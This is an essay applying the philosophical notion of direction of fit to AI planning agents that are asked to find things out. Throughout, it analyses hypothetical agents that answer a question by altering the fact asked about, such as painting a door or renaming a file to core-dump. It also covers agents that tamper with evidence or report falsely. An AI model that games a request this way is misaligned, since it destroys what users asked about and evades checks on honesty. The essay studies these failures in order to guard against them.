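# Direction of fit in agent goals: asking a machine to find something out without having it change the answer

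## Two directions of fit, and a request to find something out

In the philosophy of mind and language, direction of fit concerns whether a thought or sentence should change to match the world, or the world should change to match it. If someone believes a shop is open and it is shut, they should drop the belief. If they want the shop to be open and it is shut, they can keep the desire, and any change has to be to the shop. Philosophers therefore say that belief has a mind-to-world fit, because the mind has to conform to the world, and that desire has a world-to-mind fit. The distinction matters for building machines that pursue goals. Someone who asks a machine to find something out wants a belief that fits the world, but a machine that treats every request as a request to bring something about can fulfil it by changing the thing it was asked about.

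The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and Konek and Levinstein (2017) retell it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what she thinks he is buying. If all goes well, the two lists match. Now suppose that both lists have "butter" on them but the basket holds margarine. For the shopper, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". He should go back for butter, and it would be absurd for him to change his list to "margarine" instead. The detective's mistake is in her list, so she should correct it. Since the words and the groceries are the same in both cases, the difference has to come from what each list is for.

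After writing "butter", the detective could also make her record accurate by waiting until the man looks away and swapping the tub in his basket for butter. The record would then be worthless to whoever hired her to learn about the man's shopping, because it would reflect her choice instead of his.

John Searle extended the distinction to speech. Grano (2026), in *Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports*, sets out the resulting labels, crediting the idea to Anscombe and tracing the phrase, in a somewhat different sense, to J. L. Austin in 1953. An assertion has a word-to-world fit, so someone who calls a red door green is under pressure to take the statement back. A directive (an order or request) has a world-to-word fit, so saying "Paint the door green" to the owner of a red door puts pressure on the owner to start painting. In this scheme, beliefs have the same direction of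 fit as assertions, while desires and intentions have the same direction as directives.

"Find out what colour the door is" is also a directive. To comply, the addressee has to change something in the world, namely their own knowledge. But they make that change by forming a belief, and the belief has to match the door's actual colour. The request therefore has both directions of fit, and a listener who hears only an order to reach a certain state has missed the requirement that the belief be true.

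People rarely miss the distinction, which may be why nobody needed to spell it out for everyday purposes. Doing so is hard, and philosophers disagree about whether the two attitudes differ in what they cause, in the norms that govern them or in what makes each of them good. Grano quotes the linguist Donka Farkas, who in 1992 considered direction of fit as an explanation of verb moods in the Romance languages and rejected it because the distinction needed a more precise characterisation before anyone could use it. Programmers have at least as much reason to want that precision, since a program needs a condition it can check.

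### A door, a brush and some vocabulary

Here, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions based on it. A state is a complete way things could be at a given moment, down to the colour of every door or the name of every file. A goal is a condition that some states meet and others do not. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to one that meets the goal. An objective is the formal quantity or condition that designers build or train an agent to achieve, either a yes-or-no goal or a score that the agent tries to increase. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty).

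When the goal is to know something, the description of a state must have two parts. *Planning for Contingencies*, a work on planning under uncertainty, argues that a planner needs to represent both how things actually stand and what it knows about them. Even with both parts, these definitions don't mention direction of fit, and they treat a goal as a condition that can be reached by any route.

Suppose someone asks an agent what colour a door is. The agent can go and look, but it also has a brush and a tin of red paint. If its goal is for its answer to match the door's colour, it can paint the door red and answer "red". The answer is true, and the agent may well be more confident in it than a glance in poor light would have justified. But the person who asked may have wanted to buy matching paint for a scratch, or to recognise the house from a friend's description, and the agent has ruined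 the door for either purpose.

Here the target fact is the colour of the door. The person asking meant to set a belief-like goal, which requires the agent's answer to match a fact that is not the agent's to decide. "Make the door red" would have set a desire-like goal, which requires the agent to make some state of the world hold. An agent shows inverted fit when it treats a belief-like goal as a desire-like one and changes the fact to suit the answer.

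The problem became practical in the 1990s, when researchers began to let planners run commands on real computers. Earlier planners had mostly worked on toy problems with complete information, but a planner working in a file system had to find things out, and it always had commands available for renaming and deleting files.

In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) describe Rodney, a software robot that took goals from a user and issued commands to Unix. Suppose the user asks for the file named core-dump, the large and usually disposable file that a crashing program leaves behind. Without a further restriction, Rodney might rename a file called paper.tex to core-dump and present it as the answer. If the user then deletes that file to free space, the paper is lost. To prevent this, Etzioni and colleagues marked some goals "satisfy", which Rodney could achieve by any means,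 and others "find-out", which it had to achieve without changing the fact in question.

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) observes that an agent which deletes every file in a directory then has complete information about the directory's contents, regardless of what it knew before. This is correct as a claim about what a planner may conclude after running a command. But if an agent's goal is to know what the directory contains, and the goal doesn't specify a direction of fit, deleting every file also achieves it.

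The planners behind these robots were sound, meaning that any plan they produced would achieve its goal, given certain stated assumptions. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, warn that soundness is no safeguard, because many plans may achieve the same goal with very different side effects. A sound planner told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might erase irreplaceable documents. The problem is worse when the planner is asked a question, because the damage is to the thing the user asked about, and the user may have no way of noticing.

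### Changing the fact, changing the evidence, and lying

The painted door example is easy to confuse with other cases where an agent gets a question wrong while appearing to get it right.

An agent may tamper with the evidence. The door stays green, but the agent puts a red filter over its camera or edits the register where the owner noted the colour. If the objective scores the answer against the camera image or the register, the false answer "red" now earns full marks. An agent can also spoil evidence without any deceit. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) gives an example in which a planner can inspect an item and can also paint it. At first, a blemish on the surface is a sign of a flaw. Painting doesn't change the flaw, but it destroys that correlation, so a later inspection still gives information about the blemish but none about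 the flaw.

An agent may also report falsely. It looks at the door, registers green, and answers "red". Nothing is wrong with the door, the camera or the belief, but the agent's answer does not match what it believes.

Painting the door is the only case of inverted fit in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the agent changes the target fact. The distinction matters in practice because the usual checks catch the other cases but miss this one. An owner who walks over and compares the answer with the door will find a mismatch if the agent lied or filtered the camera, but not if it painted the door. Training the agent to be honest will not help, since the agent that paints the door reports its color truthfully. A tamper-proof camera will not help either, since it correctly shows a red door. Rewarding accurate answers is the natural remedy for lies and, if the score depends on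 the door itself, for doctored evidence as well, but it does nothing to prevent painting and may be what makes painting attractive.

Whether an act changes the fact in question or destroys evidence of it depends on what the question means. Suppose the owner asks at noon what colour the door is, and the agent paints it at one o'clock before answering. If the owner means the colour at noon, the agent has destroyed the best evidence of the fact but hasn't changed the fact, because it can't alter what colour the door was an hour earlier. If the owner means the colour at the moment of the answer, painting the door changes the fact itself. People seldom say which time they mean in ordinary speech, but an agent's objective has to specify one.

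### What a remedy has to do

A proposal for writing the right direction of fit into an objective faces three tests.

The objective itself must either give the agent no reason to paint the door or forbid it to. An agent that looks at the door only because looking is easier than painting has passed by luck, and it will paint the door when darkness makes looking harder.

It must also allow looking, together with any change that the inquiry needs. A ban on changing anything would stop the agent from painting the door, but also from opening the garden gate, switching on a lamp or wiping off dirt to see what is underneath. *How to Execute a Conditional?* (Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues, 1996) describes a robot that has to make a three-egg omelette from a supply in which some eggs may be bad. The robot can see whether an egg is bad only when the egg is in a bowl, so it has to break eggs to find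 out. Breaking an egg is irreversible, but it doesn't change whether the egg is bad. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* has a similar case, in which the obvious way to find out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15 is to dial it.

A request to find out a fact is awkward when the plan for doing so changes that fact. Scherl and colleagues note that some applications may require the plan to leave the fact as it was, while in others this requirement is unnecessary and may prevent the agent from finding any plan. They ask at least that it remain possible to recover whether the fact was originally true. Golden adds that order matters, since changing a fact before learning it obscures the answer but changing it afterwards does not. An agent that sees that a door is green and then paints it another colour has still found out what colour the door was.

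Finally, the agent must be able to compute it, and time is one constraint. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted software robots that avoid doing harm. They considered making the agent prove each action harmless before taking it, but rejected this as computationally intractable. Giving the agent a full ranking of states by desirability was little better, because in the worst case the agent would have to examine every possible plan to find the best. They settled for a list of conditions that the agent must not disturb. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each of the action's effects with each condition, and the work for one condition grows only with the number of effects times the condition's length.

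The other constraint is information, and it is the harder one to overcome when the request is a question. Weld and Etzioni's method assumes that the agent starts with complete and correct knowledge of the initial state. When an effect seems to break a rule, the planner can check whether that effect already held at the start, in which case no harm is done. An agent that has to find out the colour of a door cannot check whether painting it red would change anything, because it does not know the door's current colour. It can still follow a cruder rule, such as keeping paint off the door, because it only needs to know which actions would put paint on it. A subtler rule may require information the agent lacks. For example, "Report the colour that the door would have had if you had left it alone" seems to match what the owner wants. Once the agent has painted the door, though, nobody can observe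 that colour, and the agent has to estimate it from the same incomplete knowledge that made the question worth asking.

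## What direction of fit consists in

Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective illustrates the difference between wanting and believing, but it doesn't explain what gives a state of mind one direction of fit rather than the other. Philosophers have looked for the answer in how the state behaves, what its owner intends, the standard it has to meet, and the inferences it can be part of. Each answer would give someone building a machine something different to check or write down. Hardly any of these philosophers had machines in mind, so applying their analyses to a machine goes beyond what they claim.

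### How the state behaves

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith wanted an account of direction of fit that avoided words like "should". He was defending the Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On his account, when a person has a perception with the content that not p, where p is any proposition, a belief that p tends to go out of existence, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p. For example, on seeing a green door, someone who believed it was red stops believing so, while someone who wanted it to be red still wants that and may paint it.

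Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples to Smith's account. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but stays sure that it won't. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to do well when they start to lose. Taken literally, Smith's account classifies Fred's belief as a wish and Sue's desire as a belief. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, adds a desire that lapses without any fickleness. If I want the car to be red now and see that it isn't, I tend to give up that desire because nothing can satisfy it any more. I may want the car to be red soon, but that is another desire.

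Smith can reply that he only wrote "tends to". Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, illustrates this reply with sugar, which is soluble even when it sits undissolved in saturated water. Fred's belief may likewise have a tendency to lapse that something is blocking. Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two lines, checks with a metre stick that they are equal, and then adds strokes at the ends that make them look unequal. The belief that they are equal survives, and Law sees no reason to credit it with even a suppressed tendency to lapse. A defender of Smith could insist that the measurement suppresses the tendency. But if any stubborn state can count as a belief whose tendency is blocked, the account can no longer be used to tell which states are beliefs.

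Sobel and Copp's deeper objection concerns the perception in Smith's account. Smith could not write "a perception that not p", because perceiving that the road is wet already involves believing that it is wet, and an account of belief can't presuppose belief. Using a mere appearance instead avoids the circularity, but an appearance doesn't weaken the belief of someone who distrusts it. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road remains just as sure that the road is dry. Sobel and Copp try adding that the person must take the appearance as evidence, but to take something as evidence is to believe something about it. Smith needs a state that removes a belief exactly as a contrary belief would, without being a belief itself, and they doubt that any such state exists. Their objection is to defining belief by this one causal role, and they leave open defining it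 by a broader one. Frost points to a footnote in which Smith already moves partway toward this, preferring to talk about whole packages of dispositions.

For a machine, Smith's account would require a disposition that someone can measure. Suppose a machine stores the entry "the door is red". An engineer puts a green door in front of its camera and watches whether the machine changes the entry or paints the door red. The circularity matters less here, since the engineer can describe the camera's signal without calling it a belief. The problem of illusions remains, because a good machine ignores a camera it has reason to think is faulty, and its correct entry would then persist as a desire does. The result also depends on which actions are available, since an agent whose objective is for its answer to match the door will always correct its answer in a laboratory with no paint. A trained system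 may have no separate entry to watch. *Direction of Fit*, a forum post on language models, observes that one can read a chatbot's avoidance of a topic either as a desire or as a deeply held belief about how the assistant behaves.

### What the believer intends

Lloyd Humberstone, writing in 1992, looked for the difference in intentions that people have about their own beliefs and desires. Frost gives his proposal in notation, where Bp means that one believes p, Wp that one wants it, ¬ means "not", and the stroke means "given that":

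- Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

On this view, part of believing that the door is red is intending not to believe it if the door isn't red, and part of wanting the door to be red is intending that it be red, given that one wants it to be.

The stroke determines the direction of fit. Suppose a programmer replaces it with the ordinary "if … then" of logic and gives a planner the result as a goal. "If p is false, I don't believe p" is logically equivalent to "if I believe p, then p is true". That has the form of the condition for desire, with believing in place of wanting, and an agent can achieve it by making p true. An agent that believes the door is red could meet the condition by painting the door red. Humberstone's formula avoids this only because the falsity of p is the circumstance in which the intention applies, not something for the intention to change.

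The proposal faces several objections as an account of human minds. People can be alienated from their desires. Someone troubled by a wish to commit murder out of curiosity doesn't intend the murder to happen. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was too strong, but Frost complains that he never supplied a better word. The account also risks a regress. An intention itself has world-to-mind fit, so if background intentions give attitudes their fit, each background intention needs another behind it. Stopping the series means taking one of the two directions for granted, which is the circularity Frost objects to. Humberstone saw the problem and defended his account against one version of it. The account may also require too much of simple minds. A dog can believe that there is a cat in the tree, presumably without having any intentions about its beliefs. A defender could say that the background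 attitude need not be conscious, but the dog would still have to represent its own beliefs in some way.

In a machine, Humberstone's intention would become a higher-order rule, one about the machine's own stored states, to change any entry in the record that conflicts with what the sensors support. The regress is no longer a problem, because the designer writes the rule and doesn't need it to explain what intending is. The worry about simple minds becomes a requirement that the machine keep track of which of its stored items are beliefs, much as *Planning for Contingencies* requires a planner to keep the state of the world separate from what it knows about it. But a rule for handling conflicts doesn't stop the machine from preventing them. An agent that paints the door before it looks never has a false entry to correct, so the rule would have to cover its actions as well as its entries.

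### Where the mistake lies

Frost suggests that Humberstone could have escaped the circle by writing "Standard" where he wrote "Intend". He would then have given up looking for the source of the norm in the person's psychology, and his account would be normative, defining belief and desire by the standards that apply to them. Anscombe's question was also normative, since she asked where the mistake lies when the list and the basket disagree. Searle described the difference by which side is at fault, and Mark Platts by which side should change. Platts wrote that the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". The qualifier "crudely" is needed because nobody thinks the world should change to suit a would-be murderer.

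Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, replaces "should" with reasons, so that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's exact condition for a desire that P: if P is not the case, the state "gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A subjective reason is, roughly, one that counts from the agent's own point of view. Other considerations can outweigh it, so the would-be murderer may have such a reason and still ought not to act on it. Frost, discussing proposals of this type, finds it hard to accept that every desire gives even a subjective reason. He also doubts that the condition explains much, since anyone who already understands how reasons for belief differ from reasons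 for action does not need a theory of fit to tell them apart.

The linguist Friederike Moltmann offers a more exact version, which Grano reports. A belief is correct just in case it is true. A request imposes a standard on something else, namely the action that someone performs in recognition of it, and that action is correct just in case it satisfies the request. This has the advantage of yielding a test that speakers can apply. To call an assumption correct is to convey that it is true, while calling a desire correct conveys nothing about whether it will come true. (Konek and Levinstein prefer to start from what makes each attitude good.)

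Sobel and Copp raise two general objections to normative accounts. First, if the standard is that one ought to believe p only if p is true, we must already know which states can be true and which can only be satisfied, which is what the account was meant to explain. If the standard instead relates beliefs to perceptions, the problems with illusions and circularity return. Second, they think normative accounts get the order of explanation backwards, because a belief ought to track the facts because of what a belief is, just as murder is wrong because of what distinguishes it from other killings.

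Gregory replies to Sobel and Copp, and Anscombe's example also helps somewhat against the point about order. The detective's list is a record only because somebody keeps it as one. Sobel and Copp could answer that keeping a record is itself a fact about what the detective does, and for human minds that seems a fair answer. An artefact is a better case for the normative view. A designer can decide that a certain register records the door's colour, and from then on any mismatch is an error in the register, whatever the program does about it. A normative account therefore requires a machine to have a standard of error that its designer sets.

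The standard must cover how a mismatch is removed, as well as the mismatch itself. Once the detective has swapped the margarine for butter, her list and the basket agree, so the swap isn't an error under a standard that applies only when they disagree. Gregory's wording is better because it concerns the change that one has reason to make. Before the swap, the detective has reason to correct her list, and her belief gives her no reason to change the basket. A designer who followed Gregory would assess both whether the machine had removed the mismatch and how, but would still have to make the machine comply.

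### Fit without revision

Philosophers often class assuming and fantasising with belief, because all three represent things as being a certain way. Yet someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the door is red need not drop the assumption on seeing that it is green. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, concludes that the usual accounts conflate an attitude's fit with the conditions under which its holder ought to revise it. Archer ties those conditions to the attitude's aim. Falsity is a ground for giving up a belief because belief, unlike assuming and fantasising, aims at truth.

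Archer explains direction of fit through inference. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. If the order "Shut the office door!" replaces the first sentence, the conclusion no longer follows. On the orthodox view, which Archer doubts but grants for the argument, the statement and the order have the same propositional content, that the office door is shut, but differ in force, because the statement asserts it and the order commands it. So the inferences a sentence supports depend on both its content and its force.

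Attitudes also have a propositional content and a mode, such as believing or desiring. Archer calls the combination an attitude's psychological content, and this second kind of content gives the two-content analysis its name. An attitude has belief's direction of fit if its psychological content can be true or false, so that it can figure in a classically valid inference, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. A fan dressed as Harry Potter can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents without believing any of it. For commands, the most one can say is that anyone who satisfies "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce!" will also satisfy "Fight for freedom!", though the third command seems to follow from the first two.

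A defender of the older view might define fit by correctness instead of revision. An assumption that someone makes in order to refute it is incorrect, even if nobody should drop it yet. Archer accepts this for assumptions but not for fantasies, which are not incorrect just because they are false. His own account faces a harder objection, which Sobel and Copp raised against normative accounts. If fit depends on whether a state can be true, the analysis assumes the distinction it was supposed to explain. Archer can reply that inference provides an independent check, because we can observe which inferences people are prepared to make. But he defines the relevant kind of inference by truth, so his analysis seems more useful for sorting attitudes than for explaining what makes something a belief.

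Applied to a machine, Archer's account would restrict which stored sentences can serve as premises. If "the door is red" is on the machine's list of goals, the machine must not conclude from it that red paint will match the door. Archer's separation of fit from revision also helps planners. To work out what would happen if it painted the door red, a planner has to reason from "the door is red" while the door is still green, and an account that required revising every false premise would forbid this. But an agent could follow all these restrictions on its reasoning and still paint the door, because they don't settle whether to change the answer or the door when the two don't match. That is a question about revision, which Archer assigns to an attitude's aim rather than its fit.

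### Whether the two directions mirror each other

Frost thinks the whole idea is hopeless, and argued so again in a 2014 article, "On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit". Talk of two directions suggests a single relation that can run either way, but Frost argues that this symmetry keeps failing. Moral norms, norms of self-interest and norms of rationality all suit one side badly or explain nothing, which leaves only a bare standard of correctness. Even that standard doesn't apply equally to both sides. Every belief is either true or false, but when the man in Anscombe's example sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, he makes no purchase that could be judged correct or incorrect. The contents also differ, since people can believe propositions of any kind but normally intend actions. Loosening the account of desire until it allows a desire that 2 + 2 = 4 removes the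 link with action that made desire interesting.

Frost argues that if I can no longer get into last year's jeans, it is petulant to declare that they ought to fit me, because only an agent can respond to a demand. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was therefore comparing a belief, which is a state, with a performance, which is an event, and had no theory of two mirrored directions. *Against representations with two directions of fit* disputes a similar reading by other philosophers. It points out that both cases in the shopping story involve the same two items, the things listed and the things bought, and that only their priority changes.

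The designer of a machine does not have to settle that dispute. The designer only needs to know which thing the machine should change when its answer and the door disagree, and that rule need not be the reverse of the rule for carrying out orders. Frost's positive view is still useful. He distinguishes being mistaken from making a mistake in what one does, and he argues that one can happen without the other, as when someone means to press a button and stubs a thumb beside it without having any false beliefs. The agent that paints the door has no false belief either, so if it has gone wrong, the mistake is in what it did. But Frost judges a performance by what the agent meant to do, and an agent that set out to make its answer match the door has done that. To find fault with it, the owner has to judge it against the request, just as Anscombe's shopper would be judged against the list if his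 wife wrote it, because he would then be carrying out an order.

Law's scepticism is narrower and targets Smith's argument that no state could have both directions of fit towards the same proposition, and hence that no belief could motivate by itself. Law imagines that you are offered a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you manage it, you have evidence-based reason to drop the belief and financial reason to keep it. These reasons do not contradict each other, because they are of different sorts. Law concludes that to attribute different directions of fit to beliefs and desires is only to observe that different norms usually govern them. A designer can still use that difference. But if one part of an objective rewards a machine for the accuracy of a credence and another rewards it for holding that credence high, calling the credence a belief does not settle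 which reward prevails.

### States that seem to fit both ways

Stubborn beliefs are a difficulty mainly for Smith's account. On a normative account, Fred can still have a belief, and perhaps ought to revise it. On Humberstone's account, Fred can intend not to believe the day will be dry if rain is coming, even though he misjudges the evidence. On Archer's account, how readily Fred gives up the belief does not affect its direction of fit.

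A belief can help to cause what it represents and still be a belief. Frost's example is the belief that one is a failure, which can help to bring failure about. The example counts against identifying direction of fit with direction of causation, an idea Frost finds in David Velleman's work: what a belief represents causes the belief, whereas a choice causes what it represents. Smith's account also gives the wrong result here if "disposing one to bring p about" covers every causal route. Gregory's account gives the right one, since believing that I am a failure gives me no reason to fail. A log in which a machine's prediction came first and helped to cause the outcome therefore doesn't establish inverted fit. One would also have to know whether the machine acted in order to make the prediction true.

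Some philosophers have proposed states that are both belief-like and desire-like. The name "besire", which the literature credits to J. E. J. Altham, came out of a debate about morality, where the judgement that one ought to help someone seems both open to error and able to move a person to act. Smith called such states incoherent, arguing that nothing can both lapse and endure when perception contradicts it. Frost points out that a desire, on Smith's account, both endures and disposes one to act, and that Smith gives no reason why a state couldn't dispose one to act until a contrary perception made it lapse.

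*A State of Besire* (2021) proposes hope as a real example of a state with both directions of fit. A novelist who has sold 20 copies and hopes for the Nobel Prize has a groundless hope, just as a belief can be groundless, and the hope will probably vanish when someone else wins. But hope can outlast evidence that would end a belief. An employee whose boss has refused a rise stops believing that it will come but may go on hoping until payday. Grano also gives hope both directions, because in English a mother can hope *that* her son is a doctor or hope *for* him to be one, while "believe" takes only the first construction and "want" only the second.

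Smith's fallback is that any supposed besire breaks down into a belief and a desire. Against this, *A State of Besire* describes two people with lottery tickets who agree about the odds and both want to win, though only one hopes to. The hopeful one keeps imagining how to spend the money, and a follower of Smith might say that the two differ only in this imagining.

The four analyses disagree about hope. Smith's test, as he wrote it, classes hope with belief, because hope lapses once a person is certain that what they hoped for won't happen. Humberstone would have trouble showing that hope has desire's direction, because someone with a lottery ticket can hope to win without intending anything about the draw. Gregory can allow both directions, since hope may call for revision in light of the odds and may also give a reason to act where action is possible. Archer's test classes hope with desire,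 because "I'll retire" doesn't follow from "I hope to win" and "if I win, I'll retire".

A state can have both directions of fit without conflict if each applies to a different proposition. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something is the same as believing that one has reason to do it. Such a state represents it as true that one has a reason, and represents the action as something to be done. If evidence shows that there is no reason, one should give up the belief, and therefore the desire.

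Ruth Millikan's candidates are much simpler than hope. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) contrasts a shopping list with an inventory, as Anscombe did, and then proposes that some representations "face both these ways at once". A rough mechanical example is a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the room cools and so switches on the heating. On Humberstone's analysis the strip has no direction of fit because it has no intentions, and on Archer's it has none because it takes part in no inferences. By Smith's measure it has the mixture that Frost described, since its bend disappears when the room warms up and helps to warm the room until then. A designer's standard of error distinguishes two possible faults, the strip bending in a warm room and the heating failing when the strip bends at the right time. The first concerns the proposition that the room is cold and the second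 the proposition that it is to become warm, so the two directions don't conflict.

It is doubtful that the strip represents a goal at all. Ward (2026) argues that a state is directive only if it contributes to an outcome in a way that is not tied to any particular behaviour. A strip that can close only one switch would probably fail that test. A planner's goal that the door be red would pass, because the planner could achieve it by using a brush or a spray can, or by phoning a decorator. Artiga raises a different objection in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Teleosemantic theories use a representation's biological function to explain its meaning. Artiga argues that anyone who accepts such a theory, and also holds that simple representations both describe and direct, must accept that every representation does both, which would leave no purely descriptive ones. This conclusion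 depends on the teleosemantic theory of meaning, and an engineer can keep a machine's records separate from its instructions without adopting that theory.

The hardest case would be a state with both directions of fit towards the same proposition. Searle attributes this to declarations, such as a group's acceptance that squirrel pelt is money, which makes the pelt money by representing it as money. *Against representations with two directions of fit* replies with the example of a shopper whose list includes bananas and whose basket has none. If both the list and the basket ought to change, the shopper crosses bananas off the list and puts some in the basket, and the two still disagree. Changing both again restores the original mismatch, and the cycle never ends. A machine could get caught in the same cycle if one routine repainted the door to match the register while another rewrote the register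 to match the door.

That argument works against a state that requires both ends to change. An objective that requires only that the answer and the door agree is different, because changing either one satisfies it.

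## Wanting to know: a desire whose object is a belief

Requiring knowledge seems better than requiring only that the answer match the door, since knowing takes more than happening to be right. Wanting to know whether a door is red is a desire that only a belief can satisfy, and that belief has to fit the door, so one direction of fit is nested inside the other. They don't conflict, because the desire is for "I know whether the door is red" to be true, while the belief is about the door. For example, a patient waiting for a test result wants to know whether it is positive and also wants it not to be.

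### Questions as requests for knowledge

Questions have the same nested structure. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, classes them as directives because a questioner is trying to get the hearer to perform a speech act. He marks directives with an upward arrow, for world-to-word fit, and statements with a downward arrow, for word-to-world fit. An ordinary question is therefore a request, with world-to-word fit, for a statement, which has word-to-world fit.

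Two logicians analysed questions as requests for knowledge, rather than for a speech act as Searle does. In 1965 Lennart Åqvist paraphrased "Is John coming to the party?" as, roughly, "Let it be the case that I know whether John is coming", and Jaakko Hintikka later preferred "Bring it about that I know whether…". According to Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Questions*, Hintikka split the paraphrase into a request part, "Bring it about that", and a desideratum, "I know whether John is coming to the party". The request part is much the same in every question, while the desideratum varies. A programmer does almost the same thing by giving a planner a know-whether goal, which is the goal of ending in a state where one knows that p or knows that not p. The planner works to bring about any goal it is given, and the programmer supplies the desideratum.

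Taken literally, the paraphrase permits inverted fit. A listener could satisfy it by phoning John, talking him into coming and reporting that he will be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* illustrates the theory with "Bring it about that I know whether the cat is on the mat!", which a listener could obey by putting the cat on the mat while the speaker watches.

Critics of the analysis have mostly raised other objections. Groenendijk and Stokhof object that it makes the speaker's ignorance part of a question's meaning, although an examiner who knows the answer can ask the same question. David and Stephanie Lewis suggested replacing "I know that" with "You tell me truly that", and Åqvist agreed that this was better in several respects, including how it handles examination questions. The replacement doesn't solve the problem in the cat example, because a listener who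 puts the cat on the mat and then says "It's on the mat" has told the truth.

*Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry* (Habgood-Coote, 2025) rejects the idea that asking always directs a hearer to relieve the speaker's ignorance. Frederick Douglass asked an audience in 1852 what the Fourth of July was to the American slave, then answered the question himself. In 1900, David Hilbert gave mathematicians problems that neither he nor they could yet solve. Habgood-Coote takes asking to be a proposal that the speaker, the hearer or both answer the question, so that both know the answer. The listener with the cat can meet that aim too, since both people can now see where it is. Hilbert's problems can't be answered by changing the facts, because nobody can change whether a mathematical statement is true.

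If the paraphrase lets people answer a question by changing the fact it asks about, why do they so rarely do this? Part of the explanation may be whom they ask. Haziza, in *Questioning and Addressee Knowledge*, argues that one should put a question only to someone who knows the answer. It would be odd to ask you where Ann is if I had no reason to think you knew, though I could ask whether you had seen her. Someone who already knows where Ann is can just say so, and gains nothing by moving her. But a request to find something out normally goes to someone who doesn't know, and for them changing the fact can be quicker than discovering it.

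Many inquiries aren't addressed to anyone. *Meno's Paradox* (1986) objects that Hintikka's account doesn't fit someone alone at home who wonders whether the post has come and goes to look. Hintikka can reply that all rational knowledge-seeking consists of questions and answers with inferences in between, so the person who goes to look is asking their surroundings a question. This picture is helpful because whoever asks a question leaves the answer to someone or something else. But the goal "Bring it about that I know" doesn't require a planner to leave the answer to something else, and the planner won't add that requirement itself.

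### Deriving the painted door

An agent can meet a know-whether goal about a door's color by painting the door. The goal is that, when the plan ends, the agent knows that the door is red or knows that it isn't. An agent knows the effects of its reliable actions, so if it paints the door red, it knows that the door is red and the goal holds.

A logic of knowledge and action makes this exact. Robert Moore devised the approach in 1980, and Scherl and Levesque developed it in 1993. In the version that Scherl and colleagues use, a situation s is a stage in a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in s. K(s′, s) means that, for all the agent knows in s, it might be in s′. They then define:

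- Knows(p, s): p is true in every s′ for which K(s′, s) holds.
- Kwhether(p, s): Knows(p, s) or Knows(not p, s).

Two rules determine how knowledge changes. After an ordinary action, the situations the agent considers possible are those that result from doing the action in each situation it considered possible before. A sensing action works the same way, except that the agent also discards every situation that differs from the actual one on the sensed fact.

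Suppose the agent begins in s without knowing the door's colour. It considers two situations possible: s₁, where the door is red, and s₂, where it is green. Red paint makes the door red in either case.

1. After painting, the agent considers do(paint, s₁) and do(paint, s₂) possible.
2. The door is red in both.
3. Therefore Knows(red, do(paint, s)).
4. Therefore Kwhether(red, do(paint, s)), which is the goal.

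If the agent looks instead, and the door is green, it discards s₁. Only do(look, s₂) remains, the door is not red there, and Kwhether(red, do(look, s)) holds as well. The two plans reach the goal in different ways. Looking rules out one of the possibilities, while painting rules out neither but makes them agree about the colour. The painter still can't tell whether it started in s₁ or s₂. That difference doesn't appear in the goal, which concerns only what the agent knows at the end about the door as it is at the end. (Scherl and colleagues attach a date to the condition in their own goals, so that the robot has to learn whether it held in the earlier situation.)

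Painting works only because the paint has the same effect on every door and the agent knows that it does. Thielscher, in *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, separates these two requirements by describing what an action does separately from what the robot knows about its effects. His example is a button that opens a door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. If a robot that can't sense the door, which he calls Blindie, doesn't know whether the door is open, it still won't know after pressing the button, because the press only swaps the two possibilities. Another robot, Dumbie, can see the door but doesn't know what the button does. If Dumbie were equally ignorant about paint, it could not conclude that the door was red from having painted it. So the better an agent understands its own actions, the more questions it can settle by changing the facts.

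For some purposes, this is what a planner ought to do. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) describes a planner that works without sensing and looks for a plan that will succeed from any of the possible initial states. It may be hard to determine whether a surgical instrument is sterile, for example, but easy to sterilise it. The paper describes this as removing uncertainty by "forcing propositions into known states". Its main test problem has two packages, one of which contains a bomb, and a toilet that will disarm the bomb if the right package is dunked in it. The planner dunks both, and then knows that the bomb is safe but not which package contained it.

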